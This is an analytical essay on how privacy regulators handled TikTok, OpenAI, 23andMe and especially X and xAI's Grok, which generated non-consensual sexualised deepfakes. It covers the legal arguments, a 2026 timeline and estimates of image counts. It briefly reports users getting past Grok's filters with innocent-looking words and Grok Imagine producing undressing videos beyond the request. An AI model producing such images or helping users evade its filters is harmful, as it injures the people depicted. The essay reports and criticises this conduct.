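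23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, before the fine was final. The regulators wrote to the US official overseeing the case to insist that a buyer would have to respect Canadian and UK law, and promised to send the buyer their report. TTAM, a non-profit, acquired the business, and a spokesperson listed its commitments on privacy, according to Mindset Online's *23andMe fined £2.3M for data breach*. A sale gives regulators an unusual opportunity, because a buyer wants to know what legal problems come with the data. It also means the buyer may have to keep promises the seller made.

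### TikTok, 2023 to 2025

The four Canadian commissioners who had investigated Clearview began a joint investigation of TikTok in February 2023 and published their findings in September 2025. TikTok's rules exclude children under 13 (under 14 in Quebec), but hundreds of thousands of Canadian children use the app each year. The commissioners found that the company's age checks were inadequate and that it collected and used these children's data for targeted advertising and recommendations. They also found that it hadn't obtained meaningful consent from teenagers or adults.

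TikTok agreed to improve its age checks, explain more clearly how it uses data, and provide more privacy information in French. These are promises, so it scores level 2. The Canadian office's annual report, published nine months after the findings, repeats these promises but does not record that TikTok has kept them. An outsider could test the age checks by trying to open accounts as a child, as officials did in the 2025 sweep of children's services.

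### OpenAI, 2023 to 2026

The same four commissioners published their findings on OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, on 6 May 2026. The federal office published findings against X and xAI in June, but it ran that investigation alone.

The commissioners concluded that OpenAI had collected too much personal information to train its early models, some of it sensitive and some about children. It had not obtained valid consent, and it had released ChatGPT without fully dealing with privacy risks it knew about. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* shows how far the four offices then diverged:

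| Office | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Federal | Conditionally resolved |
| British Columbia | Unresolved, because the models rely on scraped data without the consent its law requires |
| Alberta | Unresolved, for the same reason |
| Quebec | Unresolved on consent, conditionally resolved on purposes, individual rights and accountability |

The federal office was satisfied that OpenAI's measures would greatly reduce the remaining risk to people. British Columbia and Alberta have stricter consent rules, and later safeguards cannot make up for missing consent. The two provinces acknowledged the company's efforts but left the issue open. They had ordered Clearview to stop collecting images of faces, but the published summary mentions no similar order against OpenAI.

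OpenAI now uses a tool to detect and mask names, phone numbers and other personal details in its training data. It has also set formal limits on how long it keeps personal information, and can keep particular details about a public figure out of answers. It promised further steps within three or six months, with the last deadline in early November 2026. These include warning people who use ChatGPT without an account that it may train on their chats, and testing whether its models refuse to reveal the names and birth dates of public figures' young relatives. OpenAI must report to the four offices every quarter until it has kept all its promises.

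This puts OpenAI at level 3 for changes that users can see and level 2 for the rest. Outsiders cannot inspect the filter on training data. It is also hard to say which changes the commissioners caused. They credited OpenAI with adding web search, which lets users check answers against sources, and with retiring the models it had trained unlawfully. Both would probably have happened anyway, since rival chatbots also search the web and AI companies routinely replace old models. The dated promises are better evidence of influence, because they are specific and a company would have little commercial reason to volunteer them.

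### Why some companies complied

| Case | Regulators | Time to findings | Fine by these regulators | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashley Madison | Canada, Australia | 12 months | None | 3 |
| Clearview AI | Canada (federal and three provinces) | 12 months | None | 3 for leaving the market, 1 for the faces |
| Clearview AI | UK, Australia | 15 months in Australia, 22 in the UK | £7.5 million, under appeal | 1 |
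| 23andMe | Canada, UK | 12 months | £2.31 million | 3 |
| TikTok | Canada (federal and three provinces) | 31 months | None | 2 |
| OpenAI | Canada (federal and three provinces) | About 3 years | None | 3 for some changes, 2 for others |

What a company had to lose in the regulator's country explains these results better than the regulator's power to fine. Clearview received by far the largest fines and has apparently paid none of them, while Avid Life, TikTok and OpenAI made commitments to Canadian regulators who did not fine them. Avid Life had its headquarters and about 100 employees in Canada, within reach of Canadian courts. TikTok, OpenAI and 23andMe are foreign, but they had many local users and wanted to keep them. The people in Clearview's database are not its customers, so it loses no money when they are angry with it.

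How much a company must give up to comply also matters. A longer password or a clearer notice barely affects a business, whereas Clearview's product is the collection of faces that the regulators want it to delete. Clearview had the least to lose abroad and the most to give up, so its case can't show which mattered more. OpenAI's case is more informative because the company has many Canadian users and still has not satisfied the provinces on the scraped data its models depend on. This suggests that having local users can lead a company to improve its product but not to give up the data the product is built from.

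Ashley Madison is also the only one of these cases in which the company's home regulator took part. That fits Zanfir-Fortuna's doubts about enforcing without the home authority. But her doubts concerned companies that resist, and the TikTok and OpenAI cases show that a foreign regulator can win concessions from a company that would rather settle.

### What a joint investigation costs

In the year to March 2026, Canada closed investigations of businesses after an average of seven months. The joint investigations described here took one to three years. They were harder cases, so the comparison does not fairly measure how much time cooperation adds, but the delay matters with AI products. By the time the commissioners reported on ChatGPT, OpenAI had replaced the models they had examined. At the end of March 2023, Italy's regulator, acting alone, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data.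 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy and restored it four weeks later with an age check, a fuller privacy notice and a way to object to the use of personal data for training.

Long cases also take up staff time. Complaints to the Canadian office about businesses more than doubled in a year, from 1,458 to 3,044, and the office now takes 66 days on average to process a new one, against a target of 28. Sharing a large case can save work, because one team can interview the company's staff for all the regulators, but it does not reduce the work of applying several laws to the same facts or defending each decision in court.

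Secrecy limits what investigators and the public can learn. 23andMe withheld its forensic report and some internal logs from the regulators, claiming that communications with its lawyers were privileged in Canada, the UK and the United States, so the regulators had to reach their findings without this material. Companies with lawyers in several countries can combine the legal protections of each country. After an investigation, companies such as OpenAI send progress reports to the regulators, and the public learns only what the regulators choose to publish.

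A joint finding can look weaker than it is when the regulators have unequal powers. If one can fine a company and the other can only recommend changes, the company may concentrate on the first. But the regulator with weaker powers also benefits, as Canada did when 23andMe had to answer the same questions for both offices and Canada could rely on the fixes that followed. The problem is worse when every regulator's powers are limited. The four Canadian offices could agree that TikTok had broken the law, but none of them could order it to make changes nationwide.

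Regulators sometimes get a visible change without a formal investigation. After news reports in 2024 that LinkedIn was using its members' data to train AI models without telling them first, the Canadian office contacted the company. LinkedIn paused the practice for Canadian members and resumed it in November 2025, after promising to notify them in advance and let them opt out. LinkedIn reached level 3, and this took far less work than the OpenAI case, but the company had Canadian members to lose and the regulator did not ask it to abandon the training. A joint investigation makes more sense when a company disputes the facts or when several regulators need the same evidence. Against a company like Clearview, regulators also need a body that can reach its assets, and so far only American courts have been able to do that.

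## The legal case against the operator of an image generator

Before a regulator can penalise a company, it has to show which rule the company broke, and the company can dispute every step. For example, X Corp., the operator of X, and xAI rejected Canada's findings on Grok. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded on 11 June 2026 that both companies had breached the federal act by generating sexualised deepfakes without the consent of the people depicted, and by using personal information in a way that a reasonable person would not consider appropriate. The office investigated only sexualised deepfakes, so it did not decide how the act applies to other fabricated pictures of real people.

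### Is a fabricated image personal data?

The findings include no objection from the companies to the office's view that a deepfake is personal information even when it is inaccurate. The companies mainly argued that the user was responsible.

The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar view of false information in December 2025, in a case about a Romanian classified-ads site owned by Russmedia. An anonymous user had posted an ad that falsely offered a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. Woods (2025) explains in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* that the Court treated the implied claim about the woman's sex life as sensitive data, whether or not it was true. The GDPR protects such data more strictly.

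By the same reasoning, a fake sex video contains sensitive data about the person it depicts. A fake bikini picture is less certain, because a company could say that it implies nothing about anyone's sex life. This matters because the nonprofit AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 images that Grok generated around New Year 2026 and found that over half showed people in minimal attire. The Canadian office avoided the problem by treating all sexualised deepfakes as sensitive.

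European law also lets the person depicted argue that the image is inaccurate. A controller must keep personal data accurate and take reasonable steps to correct or erase what is false. A deepfake that passes for a real recording fails that test. A company could reply that a picture is not false if it is labelled as AI-generated. The accuracy argument is therefore stronger against defamatory deepfakes than against sexual ones, which do harm even when labelled.

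### Does the model itself contain personal data?

European regulators also disagreed about whether the trained model that makes the pictures contains personal data. If it does, a company needs a legal justification for keeping the model as well as for each picture it generates. A developer would say that the model holds only numbers describing statistical patterns, and no photographs. In September 2024, Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board to settle the question.

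According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), an AI model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the risk of somebody extracting data about the people in the training set and the risk of somebody obtaining such data by querying the model, even by accident, are both insignificant. Regulators have to judge this case by case, taking into account every method that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

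The Board thought that some models could never count as anonymous, such as one tuned on recordings of a person to mimic their voice. An image model tuned on photos of one actress to produce new pictures of her is an obvious parallel. A general model that can draw a recognisable politician from a name alone is harder to classify, but it has probably retained information about that politician.

Whether a trained model contains personal data makes little difference for most nudification, because the user supplies the photo and the company handles personal data every time somebody uses the tool. The opinion matters more for companies that build an app on someone else's model. If that model still contains personal data, the Board expects them to check whether the developer trained it lawfully, including whether a regulator or court has found the training unlawful. The opinion is guidance for regulators,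 and it leaves out the rules on sensitive data, design duties and impact assessments, which are among the most important for sexual deepfakes.

### Is the user or the company responsible?

X Corp. told the Canadian office that when a user instructs Grok to make an image, the user initiates and determines any use of personal information. xAI made much the same argument. Both companies added that they did not need anyone's consent because people used the tools for "personal" and "artistic" purposes.

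The office replied that the companies had developed the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. According to their privacy policies, the companies also collect what users submit or post, and xAI's policy covers both uploaded images and Grok's outputs.

The user picks the victim and words the request, as the companies say, and may also have broken the law, but that does not clear the company. The Canadian act's exemption for personal purposes covers individuals. Its exemption for artistic purposes can cover an organisation, but only one that uses the information for nothing else, and a company that sells subscriptions and advertising has other purposes.

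The privacy policies are weaker evidence, since an online storage service also receives its customers' files without being responsible for everything in them. The better reason to hold the companies responsible is that they control how Grok responds. They chose the model and its filters, and they could have made it refuse. A photo editor installed on someone's own computer never sends the picture to its maker, whereas Grok creates the image on the companies' systems. It also publishes the result through the @Grok account, which answers users' posts on X.

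The office found both companies equally in breach, although xAI ran the @Grok account and X Corp. ran the chatbot built into X. It did not need to decide what duties a developer has when it only supplies a model to other companies' apps, as xAI also does. Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, thinks the findings are relevant to companies that integrate generative AI into their products as well as to those that develop it. That is a reasonable forecast, but the office has not yet tested it on such a company.

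In Europe, the companies would probably argue that they are only processors, which handle data on someone else's instructions. That would be difficult for a company that also uses the data for itself. In November 2026, X paused training AI models on information about third parties gathered by Grok Bot, its AI agent, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). Grok Bot is a different product from the image tool, but a company that trains its models on third parties' data is using that data for its own purposes.

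The GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activities. In 2003 the Court of Justice refused to apply this exemption to a Swedish parish volunteer who had written about colleagues on a public web page, because anyone on the internet could read it. Someone who posts a deepfake on X therefore cannot rely on the exemption, though someone who keeps the picture private might. Either way, according to the GDPR's preamble, the law still applies to companies that provide the means for such activities. The companies' "personal purposes" argument would therefore be even weaker in Europe than it was in Canada.

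### The Russmedia judgment

Russmedia removed the false ad within an hour of the woman's complaint, but other websites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000. An appeal court then ruled for the company, reasoning that it merely hosted what its users wrote, and a higher court asked the Court of Justice for guidance.

The Court ruled that Russmedia and the anonymous user were joint controllers of the personal data in the ad. Russmedia had not written the ad or shared the user's aims, but it published ads for its own commercial purposes, decided how to present them, and allowed people to post anonymously. Its terms also let it copy, change and pass on whatever users uploaded.

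The CJEU's *Data protection* (2025), a press release on the judgment, lists the site's duties as a controller. Before publication, the site must identify ads that contain sensitive data and check whether the person posting is the person described. If not, it must refuse the ad unless the person described has explicitly consented or another exception applies. It must also take security measures to stop other sites from copying such ads. The EU rules that protect hosting companies from liability for their users' content do not exempt the site from these duties.

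The operator of an image generator looks more responsible than Russmedia because it supplies the system that makes the picture. The hosting rules protect companies that store information provided by their users. A user who types a sentence has not provided the resulting picture, so the operator would struggle to call itself a host even if the judgment had gone the other way. The Court also considered an infringement very likely when a site accepts anonymous posts about someone other than the poster, according to *CJEU Case C-492/23* (2025), a summary by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA). Anonymous requests to undress a stranger are very similar to such posts.

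The judgment has limits. The law firm Linklaters notes that a joint controller is responsible only for its own area, not for what the other party does outside it. An operator might therefore be responsible for making a picture and posting it on X, but not for what the user later does with a downloaded copy. The duties the Court set out also concern publication, so a regulator would have to rely on the GDPR's general rules for pictures that a user never shared.

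Woods adds that the Court's judgments since 2020 do not bind British courts, although those courts may take them into account. An older Northern Irish case also suggests that hosting companies can use their legal protection to defend against data protection claims. A lawsuit by Jess Asato, a Labour MP, will give British judges a chance to consider who is responsible for Grok's pictures. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* that Asato filed the claim in June 2026, alleging misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law. Users had prompted Grok to show her in a bikini and, in a video, being chloroformed before a sexual assault.

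Asato's lawyers argue that the way xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built and trained Grok made these images possible. The MP has also asked for an order requiring "effective and permanent technical measures" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). In November the company, now called SpaceXSI, filed a defence denying liability (Claims Journal, 2026, *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit*). A win for Asato would give the UK regulator a precedent on the point that X Corp. and xAI contested most strongly in Canada.

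### Is consent needed, and can anyone check it?

The Canadian act accepts different forms of consent depending on the circumstances. The office required express consent for sexualised deepfakes because the images are sensitive, people who post holiday photos do not expect strangers to turn them into such images, and the risk of serious harm is high. X Corp. and xAI admitted that they had no process for obtaining consent from the people depicted, and said that obtaining it was not their job.

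The office conceded that checking consent may be impractical on a general social network or a chatbot open to anyone, but said the companies had created this difficulty through their own design choices and could not use it to avoid complying with the law. In an earlier case about pornography, it had found that websites need rigorous measures to ensure that everyone depicted has consented.

In practice, this means that a general image service has to refuse to make sexual images of recognisable people. That seems right, because the service cannot tell whether a woman has agreed to a nude picture of herself, and it loses little by refusing to make one. A specialised service could let adults edit only their own faces, matched against a live video. But it would then have to collect biometric data, and an abusive partner could force someone to sit in front of the camera.

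The consent argument is harder to defend when a regulator extends it to ordinary pictures. Someone who brightens a wedding photo with an AI tool has not asked every guest, and few people would want the law to require it. The office did not need to address this because it examined only sexual images. A broader ruling might face the Alberta judge's objection in the Clearview case that a general consent rule restricts too many ordinary uses of material on the public web.

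The GDPR makes it easier to separate ordinary edits from abusive ones, because consent is only one of six lawful bases for using personal data. A company can also rely on a legitimate interest if it passes a three-step test described by the EDPB. The interest must be lawful, clear and real. The processing must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose. Finally, the rights of the people affected must not outweigh the interest. That balance depends partly on what those people could reasonably expect.

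Brightening a wedding photo would normally pass this test, but editing it to make a guest appear undressed would fail the last step and probably the others. If the picture also counts as sensitive data, a legitimate interest is not enough, and the company needs explicit consent or one of a few narrow exceptions. A European regulator can therefore win a case over a fake bikini picture by showing that the company fails the three-step test, without proving that the picture is sensitive data.

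### Is the purpose acceptable?

In Canada, even with consent, an organisation may use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. X Corp. and xAI said they had never intended to generate sexualised deepfakes. xAI's rules forbid pornographic depictions of people's likenesses, and both companies pointed to filters they already had.

The office applied a test from an earlier Federal Court case, which considers how sensitive the information is, whether the company has a genuine business need, whether a less invasive method would work as well at a similar cost, and whether the loss of privacy is proportionate to the benefits. It accepted that an image tool serves a real business need, but found that this need did not extend to one that allows non-consensual sexual images. The office thought strong safeguards before launch could probably have prevented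 the harm while keeping the tool useful.

The companies had reason to object to how the office described their purpose. The office asked whether a service "capable of" producing sexualised deepfakes is appropriate. Almost any powerful image generator can produce them to some degree, so if capability alone broke the law, almost none could comply.

Most of the office's reasoning is narrower and more convincing. The office criticised the companies for releasing the tool without properly assessing the risk or adding robust safeguards. The companies blamed "adversarial users" who evaded the filters with innocent-looking words such as "paint" or "floss". But people had been getting round word filters for years before Grok, so a developer should have expected this.

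The office gave no figures to support its claim about similar costs. The companies' conduct is some evidence for it, since xAI began blocking such requests to @Grok on 8 January 2026, eleven days after it started investigating the problem. That suggests at least some of the missing safeguards were affordable. The office also did not say how often a filter may fail before the purpose becomes inappropriate, so a company that wanted to comply would have to guess the standard.

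### Was the impact assessment done in time?

An impact assessment should identify risks while a company can still change the product. X Corp. assessed the image model that Grok adopted in December 2024. It did not update the assessment for the July 2025 model until March 2026, after the wave of abuse. In the update, the company presented its response to the abuse as proof that its incident procedures worked.

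xAI assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account. It argued that @Grok involved no new use of data, because the account only combined two existing services, generating an image and posting it. The office disagreed because everyone who can see the thread can see the picture. This is the better view. The same software creates a much greater risk when it publishes its output under the victim's own post, where the victim's friends and colleagues will find it.

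xAI did foresee that someone might use Grok for sexual exploitation or blackmail. Among its safeguards, it limited how many requests people could make without logging in, which would push abusers towards accounts that it could ban. But it rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a low risk, and it did not consider that large numbers of users might make them at once. The limit on anonymous requests could do little about the many people who were willing to make such pictures from their own accounts.

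Canada's federal act does not expressly require an impact assessment, as Samra points out. The office therefore treated the gaps as evidence that the companies had not taken enough care, rather than as a separate breach. Under the GDPR and its UK version, a company must carry out an assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk. A missing or late assessment is a breach in itself, and a regulator can prove it by comparing two dates. X's Irish company may have written its own assessments, so the Canadian timeline does not show that it broke European law.

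### Does the law reach a foreign company?

Canada's act applies to a company abroad if it has a "real and substantial connection" to the country. X Corp. reported about 8.8 million daily users in Canada from whom it could earn money, and xAI reported about 1.3 million. Both had paying subscribers there, and their terms covered Canadian users. The office also relied on a Federal Court case about the website Globe24h to show that an online business needs no physical presence in Canada for the act to apply.

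The findings describe no challenge from the companies on this point, and one would have been hard to win. The British Columbia courts ruled against Clearview even though its connections were much weaker. The office added that X Corp. can handle the information of Canadians who do not use X, which matters for deepfakes because a victim may never have opened an account.

The GDPR applies to any company with a base in the EU, and X has one in Dublin. It also applies to a company without one if the processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the EU, or to monitoring their behaviour, which was the rule at issue in the UK's Clearview case. A nudification website with no EU base might argue that it offers its service to its customers, not to the women in their photos, so the GDPR does not cover its use of the women's data. The wording leaves some room for this argument because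 it refers to services offered to the people whose data the company processes. A regulator could answer that the photo is essential to serving a customer in the EU. That seems closer to the aim of the law, but the regulator might have to argue it in court.

### What the Irish and UK inquiries are testing

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry into X Internet Unlimited Company, X's Irish business, in February. The commission is examining potentially harmful sexualised images of people in Europe, including children, and has named four articles of the GDPR.

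| GDPR article | What the company has to show | How Canada dealt with the same issue |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | It used the data fairly, accurately and for proper purposes | Found the purpose inappropriate |
| 6 | It had a lawful basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest | Found no valid consent |
| 25 | It built data protection into the product's design | Counted weak safeguards against the purpose |
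| 35 | It assessed the impact before starting any high-risk processing | Criticised the assessments, but found no separate breach |

The Irish regulator's list of GDPR provisions does not include Article 9, which covers sensitive data, though the list is not exhaustive. The regulator may have wanted to avoid a dispute over which pictures reveal something about a person's sex life. It could still rely on the Russmedia ruling to determine who is responsible.

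The UK's ICO (2026) is investigating X's Irish company and X.AI LLC, the American developer. It will examine their legal bases, technical design choices and safeguards, and whether they used people's data lawfully, fairly and transparently. Because its investigation includes the developer, the ICO can directly examine decisions about training and filters, whereas the Irish regulator has named only the company that runs the platform. The ICO also described synthetic imagery of real people as high-risk processing, which would make an impact assessment compulsory.

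When the UK regulator opened its investigation, it said it had not reached a view on whether there was enough evidence of a breach. The Canadian findings do not bind the Irish or UK regulator, but the companies are likely to make similar arguments in Dublin and London, so both regulators can prepare their answers.

### Where privacy law runs out

These arguments all depend on a recognisable person, so they do not cover an invented face that matches nobody. Even a sexual picture of an invented child is a matter for the police, not a privacy regulator, unless the company used real children's photos to train the model or make the picture.

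A similar gap affects people who appear in a picture without being recognisable. When someone puts a celebrity's face on a performer's body, the celebrity has a claim. The performer, whose sexual image was also reused without permission, has a claim only if somebody could identify the body, for example by a tattoo. The GDPR does not cover the dead either, although EU countries may pass their own rules for them.

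Satire and news often depict people who are meant to be recognised. The GDPR requires EU countries to reconcile data protection with journalism and with academic, artistic and literary expression, and the Canadian act exempts organisations that use information only for journalism, art or literature. A broadcaster that shows a blurred deepfake in a report about the abuse should be safe under either law. An image company has a weaker claim to these protections because satirists and abusers use the same product.

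The largest gap concerns people who run a downloaded model on their own computers. No company receives the original photo or produces the generated image, and a user who shows the image to nobody may fall within the household exemption. Anyone who publishes the image loses that exemption, but the regulator must then find and pursue each person individually. The developer that released the model might still be responsible for its training data. But if the model is anonymous in the EDPB's sense, the GDPR does not cover its operation, except for any new personal data that someone feeds into it.

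Other laws have to address this. A UK law passed in 2025 makes it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, even if the creator never shares it. An EU ban on nudification tools took effect in early December 2026 (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*).

### The free-expression objection

Daphne Keller, a platform regulation scholar at Stanford and former Google lawyer, argues that data protection law is a bad tool for governing what people say online. *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech* (Keller, 2026) gives the example of a user who posts false information about the French politician Marine Le Pen. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, Le Pen can ask the platform to remove the post, and the platform must tell the user and allow an appeal. If Le Pen makes a GDPR claim about the same post,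 the platform may have to screen posts in advance and may be barred from telling the user that it has removed one.

A platform that fears a GDPR fine has good reason to delete anything doubtful. Keller cites Google's own count that about 3.2 million of the nearly 7 million web pages people had asked it to remove from search results did not qualify for removal.

Large platforms could adapt the filters they already have, but a small site like the Romanian one may not be able to afford filters. Identity checks would also end anonymous posting for people with good reason to hide their names, such as sex workers.

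Keller also criticises the Court for weighing privacy and data protection but no other fundamental rights, although its adviser, the Advocate General, had pointed out the tension with free expression. In an earlier case about copyright filters, the Court had accepted monitoring partly because the law protected parody and gave users a way to complain. The Court required no such protections in Russmedia.

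One reply is that courts can limit the Russmedia judgment to its facts. Keller (2026), in *Seven Arguments for Limiting Russmedia’s Reach in European Courts*, considers whether it might cover only sensitive data, only advertising, or only services where abuse is especially likely, and finds none of the seven arguments entirely convincing on its own. The last of these limits is one of the more plausible, but it would not help the operator of an image generator that people have already used to digitally undress strangers.

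A better reply is that an image generator that refuses a request removes nothing anyone has said, unlike a platform that deletes a post. The user can still criticise the person in words or draw a cartoon. Sexual images made without consent also add very little to public debate, and they can drive the women they depict out of it. Asato, an MP, says users made the images after she had publicly criticised Musk and Grok.

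This reply is convincing for sexual images but much less so for political ones. A filter that blocks every fabricated scene with a politician would stop a good deal of satire, and users would have nobody to appeal to. Judges in defamation cases have worked out over generations when a false or insulting portrayal is acceptable, and privacy regulators have no comparable body of decisions. Regulators have a stronger case if they start with sexual images, as the Canadian office did, and leave most disputes over political deepfakes to the courts.

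## Grok in 2026: what X and xAI changed, and under what pressure

Regulators have the strongest grounds to act against AI-generated images of real people when the images are sexual, and Grok is the largest case in which they have used those grounds. X Corp. and xAI changed the tool several times in 2026, mostly on known dates. The two biggest changes came on 8 and 14 January, before the 61 privacy authorities published their joint statement on 23 February, so the statement cannot have caused them.

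People can use Grok through the public @Grok account, the chatbot built into X, or xAI's separate website and app, known as standalone Grok. X and xAI did not restrict all three at once. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, other people can see pictures from the chatbot or standalone Grok only if the user shares a link.

Users had been able to ask @Grok to edit photos since about April 2025. The "Edit Image" button, added in December 2025, made this easier by taking them from a picture on X to Grok's standalone site, where they could alter it and post the result back on X.

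### The chronology

| Date | What X or xAI did | Pressure from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 23–24 December 2025 | Added the "Edit Image" button | |
| 28 December | Began investigating the images | News reports and complaints |
| 5 January 2026 | | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacts X |
| 8 January | Limited @Grok's image tool to paying users and blocked requests to @Grok for sexualised deepfakes | |
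| 10–11 January | | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 January | | Ofcom opens an investigation |
| 14 January | Announced wider restrictions and extended the filters to the chatbot and standalone Grok | |
| 15 January | | Canada's privacy regulator opens its case |
| 16 and 22 January | Issued stricter guidelines to X's safety staff | |
| Late January | | Malaysia and the Philippines lift their blocks, and Brazil sets a deadline for stopping the images |
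| 26 January | | The European Commission opens a case |
| 3 February | | The UK privacy regulator opens its case |
| 17 February | | Ireland's privacy regulator announces its inquiry |
| 23 February | | 61 privacy authorities publish the joint statement |
| March | Updated X's impact assessment and told Canada that violations had halved | |
| By June | Barred non-paying users from standalone Grok's "Imagine" tab and revised the filters | Canada sends its preliminary findings |
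| 11 June | Accepted audits and monitoring, but not a suspension | Canada publishes its findings |
| By 14 October | Closed gaps in X's age checks | Ofcom raises the gaps with X |
| November | Paused AI training on data about third parties from Grok Bot | Ireland's privacy regulator asks X to stop |

### The restrictions of January

The companies told the Canadian office that they began looking for offending pictures on 28 December, but the first technical restrictions came eleven days later, on 8 January. That day xAI limited image generation through @Grok to X's paying subscribers and, by its own account, stopped @Grok from carrying out requests for sexualised deepfakes. Futurism, an online magazine that kept a log of the scandal, dated the subscriber limit to 9 January and reported that paying users could still undress people in pictures. The one-day difference may only reflect time zones,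 and the accounts are otherwise consistent if users could easily get round the new filter.

Several governments had already complained by then. Ofcom (2026) had contacted X on 5 January and given it a chance to explain the images. India had issued an order to X, according to the newsletter article *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. On 6 January, *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) reported criticism from governments around the world. These governments acted separately, amid heavy press coverage, and Canada's privacy regulator did not open its case for another week. At most, one can say that the press and individual governments together probably caused the 8 January changes.

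Under the further restrictions announced on 14 January, @Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. This applied to all users, paying or not, in every location. X would also stop Grok from generating pictures of real people in bikinis and similar clothing in places where such pictures are illegal (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). xAI later told the Canadian office that on the same day it had extended its @Grok filters to the chatbot and the standalone service.

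In the week before these changes, two countries blocked Grok, and Ofcom opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. X changed course under pressure from European regulators, according to a news report reproduced by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, a nonprofit. American authorities had also begun investigating, according to The New York Times (2026), and an American company cannot easily ignore them.

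The geographical limit is the best evidence of the cause, because a company that removes a feature only where the law forbids it is probably responding to the law. This suggests that national laws, and governments willing to use them, had an effect, but it is not evidence that cooperation between regulators did.

Soon after X's announcement, officials in the Philippines and Malaysia lifted their blocks, according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis. Blocks are one of the few measures that immediately reduce a company's users, and the two governments lifted theirs while reporters were still finding that Grok could undress people. Ofcom called X's new measures "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open. Brazil's deadline came after both rounds of restrictions, so it could only have influenced what the companies did later.

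X may also have had a reason to move slowly. Vergnolle, a legal scholar who has studied how X assessed Grok's risks, points to a report in *Le Monde* that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. This is only a suspicion, but X first limited the tool to subscribers, so people who wanted to use it during the scandal had a reason to subscribe.

### How many images Grok made

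The most widely quoted figure is the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the Center took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok generated between 29 December and 8 or 9 January. According to the cybersecurity news site Red Hot Cyber, an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged whether each image was photorealistic and sexualised and how old the people in it looked. The model flagged 12,995 images, or 65% of the sample, and the Center scaled this up to 3,002,712, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

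The sample was large enough that chance alone would shift the total by only about 30,000 either way. Classifier mistakes could easily make the total wrong by 100,000 or more, because the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that were correct with the share of sexualised pictures it caught, was 95%. The estimate of 23,000 images of children rests on only about 100 pictures in the sample. People checked each of those by hand, but chance alone still leaves a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

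A classifier that looks only at the finished picture cannot tell whether the person in it exists or agreed to it, so the 3 million probably include invented people and some users' pictures of themselves. The Canadian office described the figure in its findings as an estimate of "sexualized deepfakes", but the Center's count was not limited to images of real people. *The New York Times* used a narrower definition and a shorter period, and estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised imagery of women. The two estimates measure different things, so the gap between them does not mean that either is wrong.

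For *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 images and 50,000 requests from 25 December to 1 January, without selecting for content. It found that 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. AI Forensics checked 100 images by hand and found similar proportions, though a check of that size could miss an error of ten percentage points.

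Its researchers also used Google's Gemini model to estimate ages. About 2% of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. The researchers examined those by hand and found 30 showing girls or young women in minimal attire. If such images made up the same share of the 4.6 million in the Center's count, there would be about 7,000, well below the Center's 23,000. The AI Forensics sample ended on 1 January, before the surge was over, and the two groups may have distinguished children from young adults differently. The number of such images certainly ran into the thousands, but the exact figure is unknown.

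The requests are the best evidence that the people depicted had not consented. In a policy brief on image abuse, AI Forensics found that 95% of mentions of @Grok were replies to other people's posts and that 83% of the people making requests appeared to be men.

AI Forensics sampled @Grok's output again on 13 and 14 January. Its report *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share showing minimal attire had fallen by more than 40 percentage points, to below 10%. This is the clearest measured improvement in the case, because AI Forensics took both samples from public posts, independently of the company, and the drop is far too large to be chance.

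X announced its wider restrictions only on 14 January, so most of the fall must have come from the changes of 8 January or from users' own behaviour. Restricting access to subscribers would reduce the number of pictures of every kind, but it would lower the share of sexualised ones only if non-paying users had been more likely to request them. A sharp fall in the share therefore suggests that the filter contributed. The 8 January changes to @Grok reach level 3 on the scale of change, and would need a later repeat test to reach level 4.

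The first sample began just after the "Edit Image" button launched, so it cannot show how much the button added. AI Forensics also did not measure how many pictures @Grok made in total on 13 and 14 January, so its figures do not give the number of sexualised images that remained.

### Who found that Grok still made them

The standalone service did not improve in the same way. Within days of X's announcement, *Guardian* reporters uploaded pictures of fully clothed women to the image tool Grok Imagine and asked it to put them in bikinis. The tool went beyond the request and made short videos of the women undressing, according to LBC, a British radio station. Reuters journalists also obtained sexualised pictures after the announcement.

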